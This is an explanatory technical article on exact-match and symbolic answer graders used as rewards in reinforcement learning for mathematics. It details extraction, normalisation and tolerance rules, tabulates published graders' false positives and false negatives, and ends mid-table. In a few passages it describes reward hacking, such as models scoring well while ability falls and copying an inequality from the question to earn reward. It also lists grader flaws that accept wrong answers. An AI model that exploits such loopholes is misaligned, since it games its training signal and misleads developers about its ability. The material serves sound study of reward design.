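# Exact-match answer grading as a reward in reinforcement learning for mathematics

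## How checking a final answer becomes a training signal

In exact-match answer grading, a program finds the final answer in a language model's response to a mathematics question and accepts it only if it matches a stored reference answer character for character, usually after some tidying of spaces and notation. Developers use these programs to score finished models on mathematics tests. They also use them to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces its own attempts at a question and an algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

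The second use is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or training on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that RLVR is now used to train most open reasoning models. The program may run tests on the model's code in programming tasks, while in mathematics it usually compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. The checking program is the grader, though many papers call it a verifier.

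A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens drawn gives the probability of the whole response, so for any question the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write. If asked the same question eight times, it may give eight different responses, some ending in the right answer and some not. A question's pass rate is the probability that the grader accepts the model's response to it. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities, and so moves probability from some responses to others.

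In RLVR, the model writes its own solutions, and the trainer supplies only the question, the reference answer and the grader. Supervised fine-tuning, the more traditional method, instead raises the probability of solutions that people or other models have already written.

### One training step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. One step on one question goes like this. The training software samples a group of G responses. The grader gives each response a reward r, which is 1 if it accepts the final answer and 0 if it rejects it. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, a signed weight that says how strongly the coming update will make that response more or less likely:

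Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are computed from all G rewards in the group, so a response's advantage depends on the other responses' rewards as well as its own.

Take a group of eight in which the grader accepts three. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. When every reward is 0 or 1 and the grader accepts k responses, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out. Here that is √15/8, about 0.484. Each accepted response gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each rejected response gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. Three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77, up to rounding, and the advantages in a group always cancel in this way. The rarer verdict therefore carries the greater weight per response:

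| Accepted out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

For each response, the algorithm computes the direction to move the parameters that would make the response more probable. It multiplies that direction by the response's advantage, which reverses it if the advantage is negative, and averages the results over the group. To keep the model from moving too far at once, the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any response, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Some later recipes leave out this penalty.

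When only the outcome earns a reward, as in exact-match grading, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of a response the same advantage. The grade on a short final answer therefore sets the weight on all the reasoning before it, which may run to thousands of tokens. The reward does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same response.

Only differences between rewards within the group matter. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a popular variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same after the subtraction and division. For the same reason, when all eight responses in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the group provides no training signal.

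GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, which saves a great deal of memory. The grades of the G answers are therefore the algorithm's only measure of how hard the question is for the model.

### From learned reward models to rules

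Before rule-based rewards, the established method of reinforcement learning for language models took its rewards from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *DeepSeekMath* also used a reward model with GRPO, although later work closely ties GRPO to rule-based grading. It sampled 64 responses to each question and scored them with a trained network. That network had learned from the verdicts of a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct, so the rule affected the reward only indirectly. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeekMath* also warns that algorithms of this kind rely fully on the reward they receive, although even a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning had about 20% of its labels wrong.

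*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, removed the reward model and introduced the name RLVR. For GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, its grader compares the last number in the response with the reference answer. A match earns a reward of 10 and anything else earns 0. The paper presents this as a simplification of earlier methods in which models learned from their own successful attempts. After training with PPO, GSM8K accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% for the smaller of two models and stayed at 93.5% for the larger. Adding a reward model's score to the rule-based reward gave worse results than using the rule-based reward alone.

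The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes a rule-based reward for mathematics questions with a definite result. The model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a rule checks it. The report calls this approach "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined GRPO with rule-based rewards and made the combination popular. Its list of contributions credits Junxiao Song with both proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics.

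Researchers at DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The mathematics part of the training data held 26,000 questions from exams and competitions, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. The researchers left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training also included programming and logic questions, so the mathematics grader was not solely responsible for the gain. Still, the result persuaded much of the field that a model could learn to reason from little more than a check on its final answers.

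R1-Zero's reward was the sum, with equal weight, of an accuracy reward and a format reward, which the model earned by putting its reasoning between designated tags. The accuracy reward also has a formatting condition, since a correct answer outside the expected place may earn nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later recipe, dropped format rewards on the ground that they can hinder exploration, and rewarded correctness alone. That reward still depends on form, because a program has to find the answer and match it.

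*DeepSeek-R1* avoids neural reward models for reasoning tasks mainly because of reward hacking, in which a model in training comes to produce responses that score well without being good. The researchers say they had observed this in large-scale reinforcement learning, and add that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. In their example, which used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising during training while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming competition problems, fell. This is good evidence that a learned reward can rise while ability falls, but weaker evidence about networks trained specifically to judge mathematical answers, since the example did not involve one. *DAPO* nevertheless cites reward hacking as its reason for using a rule-based reward.

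Rule-based grading was also more practical. By the figures in *DeepSeek-R1*, the R1-Zero run took 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses to grade. That is too many for people to mark, and using a large language model as the judge is slow. *Silence the Judge* (2026) compared training with GPT-4o as the judge to its own method, which needs no outside judge. Its method trained about twice as fast, and rule-based checking took about as long as that method. DeepSeek's rule-based module, which ran code as well as matching answers, still tended to be time-consuming, so the engineers hid the delay by running it alongside other work. But it didn't require loading a model into GPU memory.

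A rule also produces the same verdict every time for the same answer and reference, unless the program times out. Anyone with the code can find out why it produced that verdict.

Of these attractions, resistance to manipulation needs the most care. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have widely assumed RLVR rewards to be difficult to game, and caution that "a verifier is not an oracle". Even where the assumption holds, it concerns only wrong answers that the grader accepts, not right answers that it rejects. For example, a grader that rejected every response would be impossible to fool, but it would be useless as a source of reward.

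### Two kinds of wrong verdict

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes the grader as a program that takes a piece of text out of the response, normalises it (rewrites it by fixed rules) and compares it with the reference. Each of these operations involves choices by the programmer, and each can go wrong. With two possible truths and two possible verdicts, there are four outcomes:

| | Grader accepts (reward 1) | Grader rejects (reward 0) |
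|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | right verdict | false negative |
| **Answer is wrong** | false positive | right verdict |

A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi define both errors relative to the reward the designer intends. They point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps counts as a false positive. Final-answer grading usually judges only the answer.

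The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. It can differ greatly from the share of rejected answers that are correct, which also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a grader has a false negative rate of 10% and never accepts a wrong answer. If 40 of 100 answers are correct, it rejects 64, of which 4 are correct, or about 6%. If 80 are correct, it rejects 28, of which 8 are correct, or about 29%.

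Suppose that in the group of eight, the reference answer is 1/2, three responses give 1/2, a fourth gives 0.5, and the other four are wrong. A grader that recognised all four correct answers would give each of them an advantage of +1. A grader that compares the strings as written accepts only three, so the response ending in 0.5 gets −0.77 and the other three get +1.29. The update then makes a correct solution less likely, including its sound reasoning, and favours one way of writing a half over another. A false positive has the opposite effect. If the fourth response had been wrong and the grader had accepted it, its advantage would have risen from −0.77 to +1, and the update would have reinforced the mistake.

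GRPO cannot detect either error because it receives only the rewards. The grader checks only the written answer, while the designer cares whether the mathematics is right. The method works because the grade usually reflects whether the mathematics is right. How often it doesn't, and what a model learns from those cases, are open questions.

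## Extraction, canonical forms and equivalence

Most graders for mathematics follow the three steps that Xin describes: they extract the final answer from the response, normalise it and compare it with the reference answer. They may compare the answers as strings or as mathematical objects. Many graders give a reward of 0 both to a response with no recognisable answer and to one with a wrong answer. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for programmers who write graders, recommends keeping extraction separate from comparison so that developers can tell these cases apart.

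### Extraction

Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{1}{2}` prints a half as a stacked fraction and `\boxed{}` draws a box around its contents. Many prompts ask for the final answer in a box. The grader takes the last box in the response, because earlier ones may hold intermediate results. Reading only up to the first closing brace would extract `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, so the usual code adds one to a counter at each opening brace, subtracts one at each closing brace, and stops when the counter returns to zero.

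DAPO's grader looks for the word "Answer" instead. The full program appears in *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, a copy NVIDIA adapted for its training library. The program keeps only the last 300 characters of the response. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, has 159 characters. The program then finds the last "Answer:" and keeps the rest of that line. If there is none, it uses the placeholder `[INVALID]`, which matches no reference answer, so the reward is 0.

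Those few lines can reject many correct answers. A response gets no credit if it ends in `\boxed{113}` without an "Answer:" line, or if it gives the right line and then adds more than 300 characters of commentary. If the model bolds the label with Markdown asterisks, the asterisks either break the pattern or end up in the extracted answer. `Answer: 113.` fails because of the full stop, but `Answer: $113$.` passes because a later rule keeps only the text between the dollar signs, which mark mathematics in LaTeX.

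Reading only the end of a response saves time. According to a comment in the code of XTuner, a training toolkit, pattern matching can be slow on very long strings, and the answer to a mathematics problem usually comes at the end. XTuner's grader for GSM8K has two modes. In strict mode, the number must follow four hash signs, while in flexible mode, the grader takes the last number it finds. Oumi, another toolkit, uses a version of the same code, with a comment that strict mode "also tests the formatting of the model".

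A response that hits its length limit often has no marked answer, and graders score this case differently from one another. DAPO's grader gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer. In TorchRL, PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer between the required tags earns 0.1, and a response without the tags earns 0 (*Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1 that gives 2 for a match, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 for an answer that is missing or that the program cannot parse.

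Other graders search the rest of the response if they find no boxed answer. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* is a simplified version of the grader for Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematical models. It looks for the last box, then a phrase such as "the answer is", then the last number in the response. An unfinished solution can therefore earn the full reward if its last number happens to equal the reference. If the text breaks off inside the box, the program grades whatever is there, so `\boxed{12` counts as 12 even if the model was about to write 125. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) leaves out the last-number fallback for MATH because it would credit chance matches with digits in the reasoning and favour models that write shorter solutions.

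The ModelScope code also runs the reference answer through the same extraction. If the reference is `\frac{1}{2}` without a box, the program falls back on the last number, 2, so it accepts 2 and rejects 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

### Normalisation

Most normalisers are adapted from a few pieces of code. The MATH dataset came with one in 2021. Google researchers wrote another for Minerva, a 2022 mathematical language model, and OpenAI published a third with PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on individual solution steps. Programmers have copied and combined them ever since. According to the header of VLMEvalKit's `math_utils/grader.py`, its logic is "largely copied" from the MATH release, with borrowings from PRM800K and two other projects. The main function in DAPO's grader is named `is_correct_minerva`. The UK AI Security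 Institute's *MATH* evaluation, which offers rules from both the MATH and Minerva lines, received a correction to its handling of dollar signs and spaces as late as May 2026.

DAPO's rules are typical of the family. The program keeps only what follows the last equals sign, so "x = 5" becomes "5". It deletes the articles "a" and "an", all spaces, and a list of words. The list includes units such as "cm" and "hours", as well as "childrentickets", which presumably came from one particular question. The program expands LaTeX shorthand, turning `\frac12` into `\frac{1}{2}`. If only digits and commas remain, it drops the commas, so 1,000 becomes 1000. Finally, it checks whether the answer and the reference are identical strings.

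These rules are an attempt at a canonical form. Exactly defined, a canonical form is a function c that assigns a string to every expression, such that

c(a) = c(b) if and only if a and b are equal.

With such a function, exact match would never make a mistake about equality. The "if and only if" contains two separate promises, and a normaliser can break either. It can merge unequal answers by giving them the same string, which produces false positives. It can also leave equal answers apart by giving them different strings, which produces false negatives. The published code does both:

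| Rules | Two answers | After normalisation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | `1,2` and `12` | both `12` | merges a pair with a number |
| DAPO | `x>=3` and `x<=3` | both `3` | merges opposite inequalities |
| DAPO | `2a + b` and `2 + b` | both `2+b` | merges two expressions, by deleting "a" as an article |
| DAPO | `\dfrac{1}{2}` and `\frac{1}{2}` | unchanged | leaves apart two print sizes of the same fraction |
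| ModelScope | `a+c` and `g+h` | both `+` | merges two sums, by deleting letters as units |
| PyTorch, string rules | `{1,23}` and `{12,3}` | both `{123}` | merges two sets |

How much these flaws matter depends on the questions. DAPO rewrote its questions to have integer answers, for which most of the flaws are harmless. The same code becomes much less reliable when another team uses it to grade algebraic answers.

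Deleting more text from answers makes a grader match some unequal answers as well as some equal ones. The list of units in the ModelScope code, taken mainly from a dataset of word problems, contains "monkey", "soldier" and "apple" as well as single letters such as "a", "c", "g" and "h". Deleting these makes sense for "12 apples" or "5 g", but it corrupts an answer in which the letters are variables.

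### Where canonical forms exist

A simple canonical form for an integer is its decimal representation without leading zeros or separators. For a fraction, a program can divide the numerator and denominator by their greatest common divisor and keep the denominator positive. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 36 is 12, so 12/36 becomes 1/3, as does every other fraction equal to one third. A program can also compare fractions without reducing them by cross-multiplying, since a/b equals c/d exactly when ad = bc. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3 because 12 × 3 = 36 × 1.

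Polynomials with fractions as coefficients have a canonical form too, which the program produces by multiplying out the brackets, gathering like terms and listing them in a fixed order. A finite set has a canonical form if its elements do, since the program can sort the elements and remove duplicates.

A program that computes a canonical form can test equality by comparing strings, so wherever equality is undecidable, no program can compute a canonical form. Conversely, a program that can always decide whether two expressions are equal can find a canonical form by listing all expressions from shortest to longest and taking the first one equal to the given expression. This search always ends, but it would be far too slow to be practical.

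Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can correctly decide in every case whether an expression in a variable x is zero for all x, even when the functions involved look quite ordinary. His result covers expressions built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and x using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition, and the exponential, sine and absolute value functions. Since a = b means that a − b is zero, no program can decide equality for these expressions either.

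In its modern form, the proof turns a question about whole numbers into a question about functions. No program can decide, for every polynomial P with integer coefficients, whether the equation P = 0 has a solution in integers. Now sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is an integer. The sum

P(x₁, …, xₖ)² + sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₖ)

is therefore zero at some real point exactly when P = 0 has an integer solution. With more work, one can construct from it a function f of a single variable that drops below 1 somewhere if the solution exists, and nowhere if it doesn't. The expression |1 − f| + (1 − f) is zero wherever f is at least 1 and positive wherever f is below 1. It is zero everywhere exactly when P = 0 has no integer solution, so a program that always recognised zero could settle every such equation.

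Mathematicians have since proved similar questions undecidable for smaller classes of functions. Laczkovich's *Elementary functions* shows that a related question, whether a function has a real root, is undecidable even for sums, differences and products of 1, x, sin xⁿ and sin(x · sin xⁿ). This is the smallest class for which that question is known to be undecidable.

Richardson's theorem rules out a perfect grader for all elementary expressions, but it concerns functions of a variable, and few competition answers are close to the cases it covers. Equality is decidable for numbers made from integers with roots, such as √8 and 2√2. For constants that also involve exponentials and logarithms, Richardson later developed an equality test that always finishes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

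Real programs fail on much simpler expressions because their developers trade completeness for speed. STACK, a system that marks students' mathematics online, compares two expressions by simplifying their difference and checking for zero. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* documents that this test cannot establish that Cardano's expression ∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10) equals 2. The expression contains only roots and integers, so Richardson's theorem does not explain the failure. STACK also treats the sets {−√2/√3} and {−2/√6} as different, although their elements are equal, unless the teacher asks for a particular simplification first. Polynomials such as (x − a)¹⁰⁰ have a canonical form, but STACK's developers avoid multiplying out every expression because the result can grow too large and take too long to compute.

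### Comparison by value

If the strings differ, a grader can still compare values, most simply by converting both answers to decimals and allowing a small difference. *Entropy Regularization* allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, while the ModelScope code uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. If the reference is 1.41421356, an answer of 1.4142 passes at 10⁻⁴ but fails at 10⁻⁶.

A relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts any whole-number answer that is off by one once the reference is 10,000 or more. Gupta and Joshi mention an audit that found a grader with this flaw. It doesn't affect the AIME, whose answers never exceed 999. But the ModelScope code also accepts the reference multiplied or divided by 100, to allow for percentages, and this affects small integers too. If the reference is 5, then 500 and 0.05 both pass.

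Comparing decimal values cannot prove that two answers are equal, however tight the tolerance. For example, e^(π√163) differs from the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than 10⁻¹², so the two match when compared to 15 significant digits.

Symbolic comparison parses answers into mathematical expressions and compares those. The best-known open tool is Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, which relies on the Python computer algebra library SymPy. Math-Verify searches the response with a series of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and tries the last match for each pattern first. It keeps the first candidate that it can convert into a SymPy object. It then compares this candidate with the reference answer, starting with quick tests such as whether the normalised strings agree or the expressions have the same structure. For numerical expressions, it checks whether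 the values agree to a set precision and whether their difference simplifies to zero. It has separate tests for sets, intervals, matrices and inequalities.

Six pairs of answers show the difference between this procedure and DAPO's string comparison:

| Reference | Answer | DAPO's string rules | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 12/36 | reject | accept: the difference is zero |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | reject | accept: the values agree |
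| 2√2 | √8 | reject | accept: the difference simplifies to zero |
| {1, 2} | {2, 1} | reject | accept: sets have no order |
| 1 < x < 2 | (1, 2) | reject | accept: the interval solves the inequality |
| (1, 2) | 1 < x < 2 | reject | reject, by default |

The last two rows contain the same pair with the reference and the model's answer swapped. Hugging Face's developers made the test one-sided on purpose, because the reference answer to an inequality problem is often an interval, and a model could otherwise earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. A setting turns this protection off.

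Math-Verify's developers also recommend different settings for training and testing. By default, Math-Verify repairs malformed LaTeX, such as a fraction without its braces. For rewards, the developers advise turning this repair off so that the model has to write valid LaTeX. Some mathematically correct answers then earn no reward because their LaTeX is malformed.

Symbolic comparison can also fail when the parser cannot read the answer or the simplification runs for a very long time. *Entropy Regularization* stops each symbolic check after 5 seconds, while CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, allows 30 by default. TorchRL uses Math-Verify if it is installed and plain string comparison if not, so the same training script can give different rewards on two machines. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that Math-Verify agreed with the true labels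 in only about 6% of 168 test cases involving more complicated objects.

### When the form is part of the answer

Suppose a model is asked to expand (x − 1)² and replies (x − 1)². A symbolic grader accepts this copy of the question because the difference between it and the reference answer, x² − 2x + 1, simplifies to zero. The task was to change the form of the expression without changing its value, so checking only the value cannot show whether the model did it. The same problem arises with factorisation and simplification questions.

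Teachers met this problem long before anyone trained language models. In an example from STACK, a student has to expand (x + 1)² and writes x² + x + x + 1. The brackets have gone, but the student has not added x and x. Another writes 2x + x² + 1, which has the right terms in an unusual order. Whether these deserve the mark depends on what the teacher wanted to test, so STACK provides several senses of "the same":

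- identical structure, under which 0.5 and 1/2 differ;
- equality up to reordering and regrouping, under which, as STACK's *Rules-based answer tests* explains, a + b equals b + a but x + x does not equal 2x;
- algebraic equivalence, under which all of these pairs are equal.

STACK also tests form separately. Its *Algebraic Form* lists checks for factored expressions, single fractions, lowest terms and other forms. Some also test equivalence with the reference answer, but the lowest-terms check ignores it. In STACK's *LowestTerms* results, this check passes 0.33 and fails 2/4 whatever the right answer is. A grader for "write 12/36 in lowest terms" would need to test both that the value is 1/3 and that nothing remains to cancel.

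The PRM800K grading code accepts 0.5 for 1/2, but if both the answer and the reference are fractions, it requires the strings to match. It therefore rejects 12/36 for 1/3, even though SymPy could easily confirm that they are equal.

"In simplest form" is harder to turn into code. Carette (2004) observed in *Understanding Expression Simplification* that computer algebra textbooks did not define simplification, although it was among the most heavily used commands in the major systems. The expression 1 + √2 is clearly simpler than ∛(7 + 5√2), which has the same value, but few people would want 2^(2^1024) − 1 written out in digits. Carette proposed calling one expression simpler than another if it means the same in every context and has a shorter description. School conventions do not always favor the shorter form. Many teachers want √2/2 rather than 1/√2, and STACK's lowest-terms check also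 requires a denominator without roots. "Factor completely" also needs a convention, because x² − 2 cannot be factored over the rational numbers but factors as (x − √2)(x + √2) over the reals.

Removing units can make a grader accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. DAPO's rules delete "cm", "km" and "meters", so they treat 5 cm and 5 km as equal and 2 meters and 200 cm as different. This is harmless when the question specifies the unit, but when choosing or converting the unit is part of the problem, the grader discards information it should check.

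Number bases raise a similar difficulty. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a language model as a grader and told it to accept "11" when the reference is 11 in base 6. This is sensible if the question asked for a base-6 answer, since the response only omits the subscript. Otherwise the grader would accept a wrong answer, because "11" would mean eleven and 11 in base 6 is seven.

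The same instructions count 5.656854249492381 as correct for 4√2. The decimal is extremely close but not equal, so it should not be accepted when a question requires an exact value. When a question requires two decimal places, the right answer is 5.66, and 4√2 is not in the requested form. No single tolerance suits both questions, so NVIDIA's guide recommends choosing the tolerance based on the units and precision of the task.

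Whether the order of values in an answer matters depends on the question. If the correct answer is "1,2", then "2,1" is also correct when the values are the roots of an equation, but wrong when they are the coordinates of a point. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, an evaluation library, has a separate option for comparing answers as sets, but someone who knows the question has to decide when to use it.

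The prompt can remove many of these ambiguities. DAPO's prompt instructs the model to end with a line of the form "Answer:" followed by the answer, and its grader searches for that line. Hugging Face advises users of Math-Verify to request a boxed answer. The prompt should also specify the mathematical form of the answer. If the grader compares strings and the reference answer is 1/3, the prompt should specify a fraction in lowest terms and how to write it. If the grader requires an interval, a unit or a set number of decimal places, the prompt should include that requirement.

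Whether a grader should accept 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3 depends on the question. If the question asks only for the value, rejecting 12/36 is a false negative. If it asks for lowest terms, the rejection is correct, and accepting 12/36 would be a false positive. When the grader requires a form that the prompt never mentions, the model can learn of the requirement only from its rewards, and it receives the same 0 for an unexpected notation as for a mathematical mistake.

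## Grader strictness and its measured errors

Grader A is stricter than grader B if B accepts every response-and-reference pair that A accepts and at least one more. A then rejects every answer that B rejects, so it has at least as many false negatives as B and at most as many false positives.

Some changes to a grader can affect its strictness in only one direction. Adding a rewriting rule at the end of a normaliser can only loosen exact match, because two identical strings stay identical when the same rule rewrites both. When two graders are combined, a program that accepts an answer if either grader does is at least as loose as either one alone, while a program that requires both to accept is at least as strict.

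### Place, form and value

A grader can be strict about where the answer appears, how it is written, and how closely its value must match the reference. The old grader of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, was strict about all three. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists its failures on 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. Models had to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grader found no answer in a response that ended with `\boxed{5} cars` instead. It also failed to read some answers because of their form, including intervals, matrices and "100%". It read 0.333333 but rejected it as a match for 1/3, which is reasonable only if the question asks for an exact value.

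When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 submitted models with Math-Verify, scores rose by an average of 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled. These models usually box their answers, and the old grader was too strict about where an answer appeared to extract them, so it had greatly understated the models' mathematical ability.

The three kinds of strictness can vary independently. The ModelScope grader is loose about place and value because it has a last-number fallback and a numerical tolerance, while DAPO's is strict about both. A grader that is strict about form can reject an answer over details that have no mathematical meaning. *TinyV* (2025), a study of false negatives, gives the example of `f(x)=2x` failing against the reference `f(x) = 2 x`. In a MATH-500 case from *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), two graders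 rejected the answer "C" because the reference was `\text{(C)}`.

### Graders that cannot be ranked

For many pairs of graders, neither is stricter, because each accepts answers that the other rejects. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found a simple example when comparing extractors from public code. The MATH evaluation code reads the last box, so if the right choice is B, it accepts `\boxed{B}` but rejects "Answer: B". OpenAI's simple-evals does the reverse because it looks for a line beginning "Answer:".

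Xin tested graders on reference answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning. When only spacing or punctuation changed, Math-Verify in its default configuration rejected 37.2% of the rewrites, while a string normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's code rejected 4.4%. For rewrites of square roots, Math-Verify rejected 0.2% and the string normaliser 35.1%, so neither grader was stricter in both categories.

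Even two configurations of Math-Verify cannot be ranked by strictness, because each accepts some rewrites that the other rejects. The default parses LaTeX, and the other parses only plain expressions such as 1/2. They disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 rewrites. Xin's counts imply that only the LaTeX configuration accepted about 13,800 of these, and only the plain one accepted about 1,800. The library's name is therefore not enough to identify the grader. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports that Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` as a match for `\frac{1}{4}`. In Xin's audit, the plain configuration rejected this kind of rewrite and the LaTeX one accepted it.

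Switching from one grader to another can reduce both kinds of error only if the two cannot be ranked by strictness. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 750 responses to 250 problems that are hard to grade automatically. Its reported percentages work out to about 386 correct responses and 364 wrong ones. The string grader in verl, a widely used training library, accepted 39 correct responses and 1 wrong one. verl's wrapper around Math-Verify accepted 264 correct responses and no wrong ones, while Math-Verify called directly accepted 149 correct responses and 6 wrong ones.

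The string grader rejected nine out of ten correct responses but accepted a wrong answer that the wrapper rejected, so it was not stricter than the wrapper in every case. The wrapper made fewer false rejections and fewer false acceptances than either alternative. Half of the problems came from a set that was prone to false negatives or hard to verify, so these acceptance rates are probably well below those on ordinary questions.

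### Measured false negatives

Xin used a program to construct correct answers instead of collecting them from models. The program rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop after a fraction. Any rejection of these rewrites is a false negative, so nobody has to judge the answers. The references came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math, plus 2,000 that Xin generated because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the collected answers. The audit used 43 types of rewrite, including some that changed the meaning to test for false positives, and produced 307,420 verdicts from four graders.

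| Grader | Rewrites Xin counted | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade: exact, numerical, then symbolic | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 42% |

Xin's range of 53.8% to 95.2% counts each grader only on the forms of answer it is meant to handle. For the string normaliser, these exclude sets and unreduced fractions, and it rejected all 2,696 rewrites of those kinds. The last column, calculated from Xin's counts, includes them, and the string normaliser no longer leads the cascade there. The cascade is also slightly ahead in Xin's own figures when the generated references are left out, at 88.3% to 87.8%.

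The cascade never rejected a rewrite, but it failed to parse 12.7% of them and returned no verdict on those. Xin separates parsing failures from rejections because the two need different repairs. In training, though, both may receive a reward of 0.

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the default Math-Verify configuration's failures, with a final full stop or line break as the main cause. Xin concludes that developers could remove most of the errors by tidying strings, without difficult work on LaTeX parsing. However, the 93.0% partly reflects the composition of the audit, which contained 15,704 whitespace and punctuation rewrites but only 634 set rewrites. Math-Verify rejected the two types at nearly the same rate, 37.2% and 37.5% respectively.

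*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on answers written by models. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance).

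They report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Recall is one minus the false negative rate. On responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models, all three graders had a precision of about 99% or higher on every dataset. Their recall varied more:

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
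|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl string grader | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math grader | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The paper's headline recall of 86% is for the string grader, whose lowest recall was 78%, on the difficult Skywork-OR1 dataset. The graders that can interpret LaTeX did better but still rejected more than a tenth of the correct answers on that dataset. Rule-based grading rejected correct answers such as 45° for π/4 and n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 for the number of ways to choose four things from n. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based grader tested on the easier MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

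Recall was also lower on stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two models that reason at length, well below its recall on the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers graders misjudge more often. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because the stronger models also write in a different style, but the fall in recall on Skywork-OR1 is consistent with it.

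The choice of grader can affect a benchmark score more than the choice of model. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three graders to the same outputs from Qwen3-8B, eight per question. The post calls this model "base" because the author had not trained it further, but Alibaba had already trained it to reason at length and box its answers. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model often boxed its answer and left out the line.

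| Grader | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
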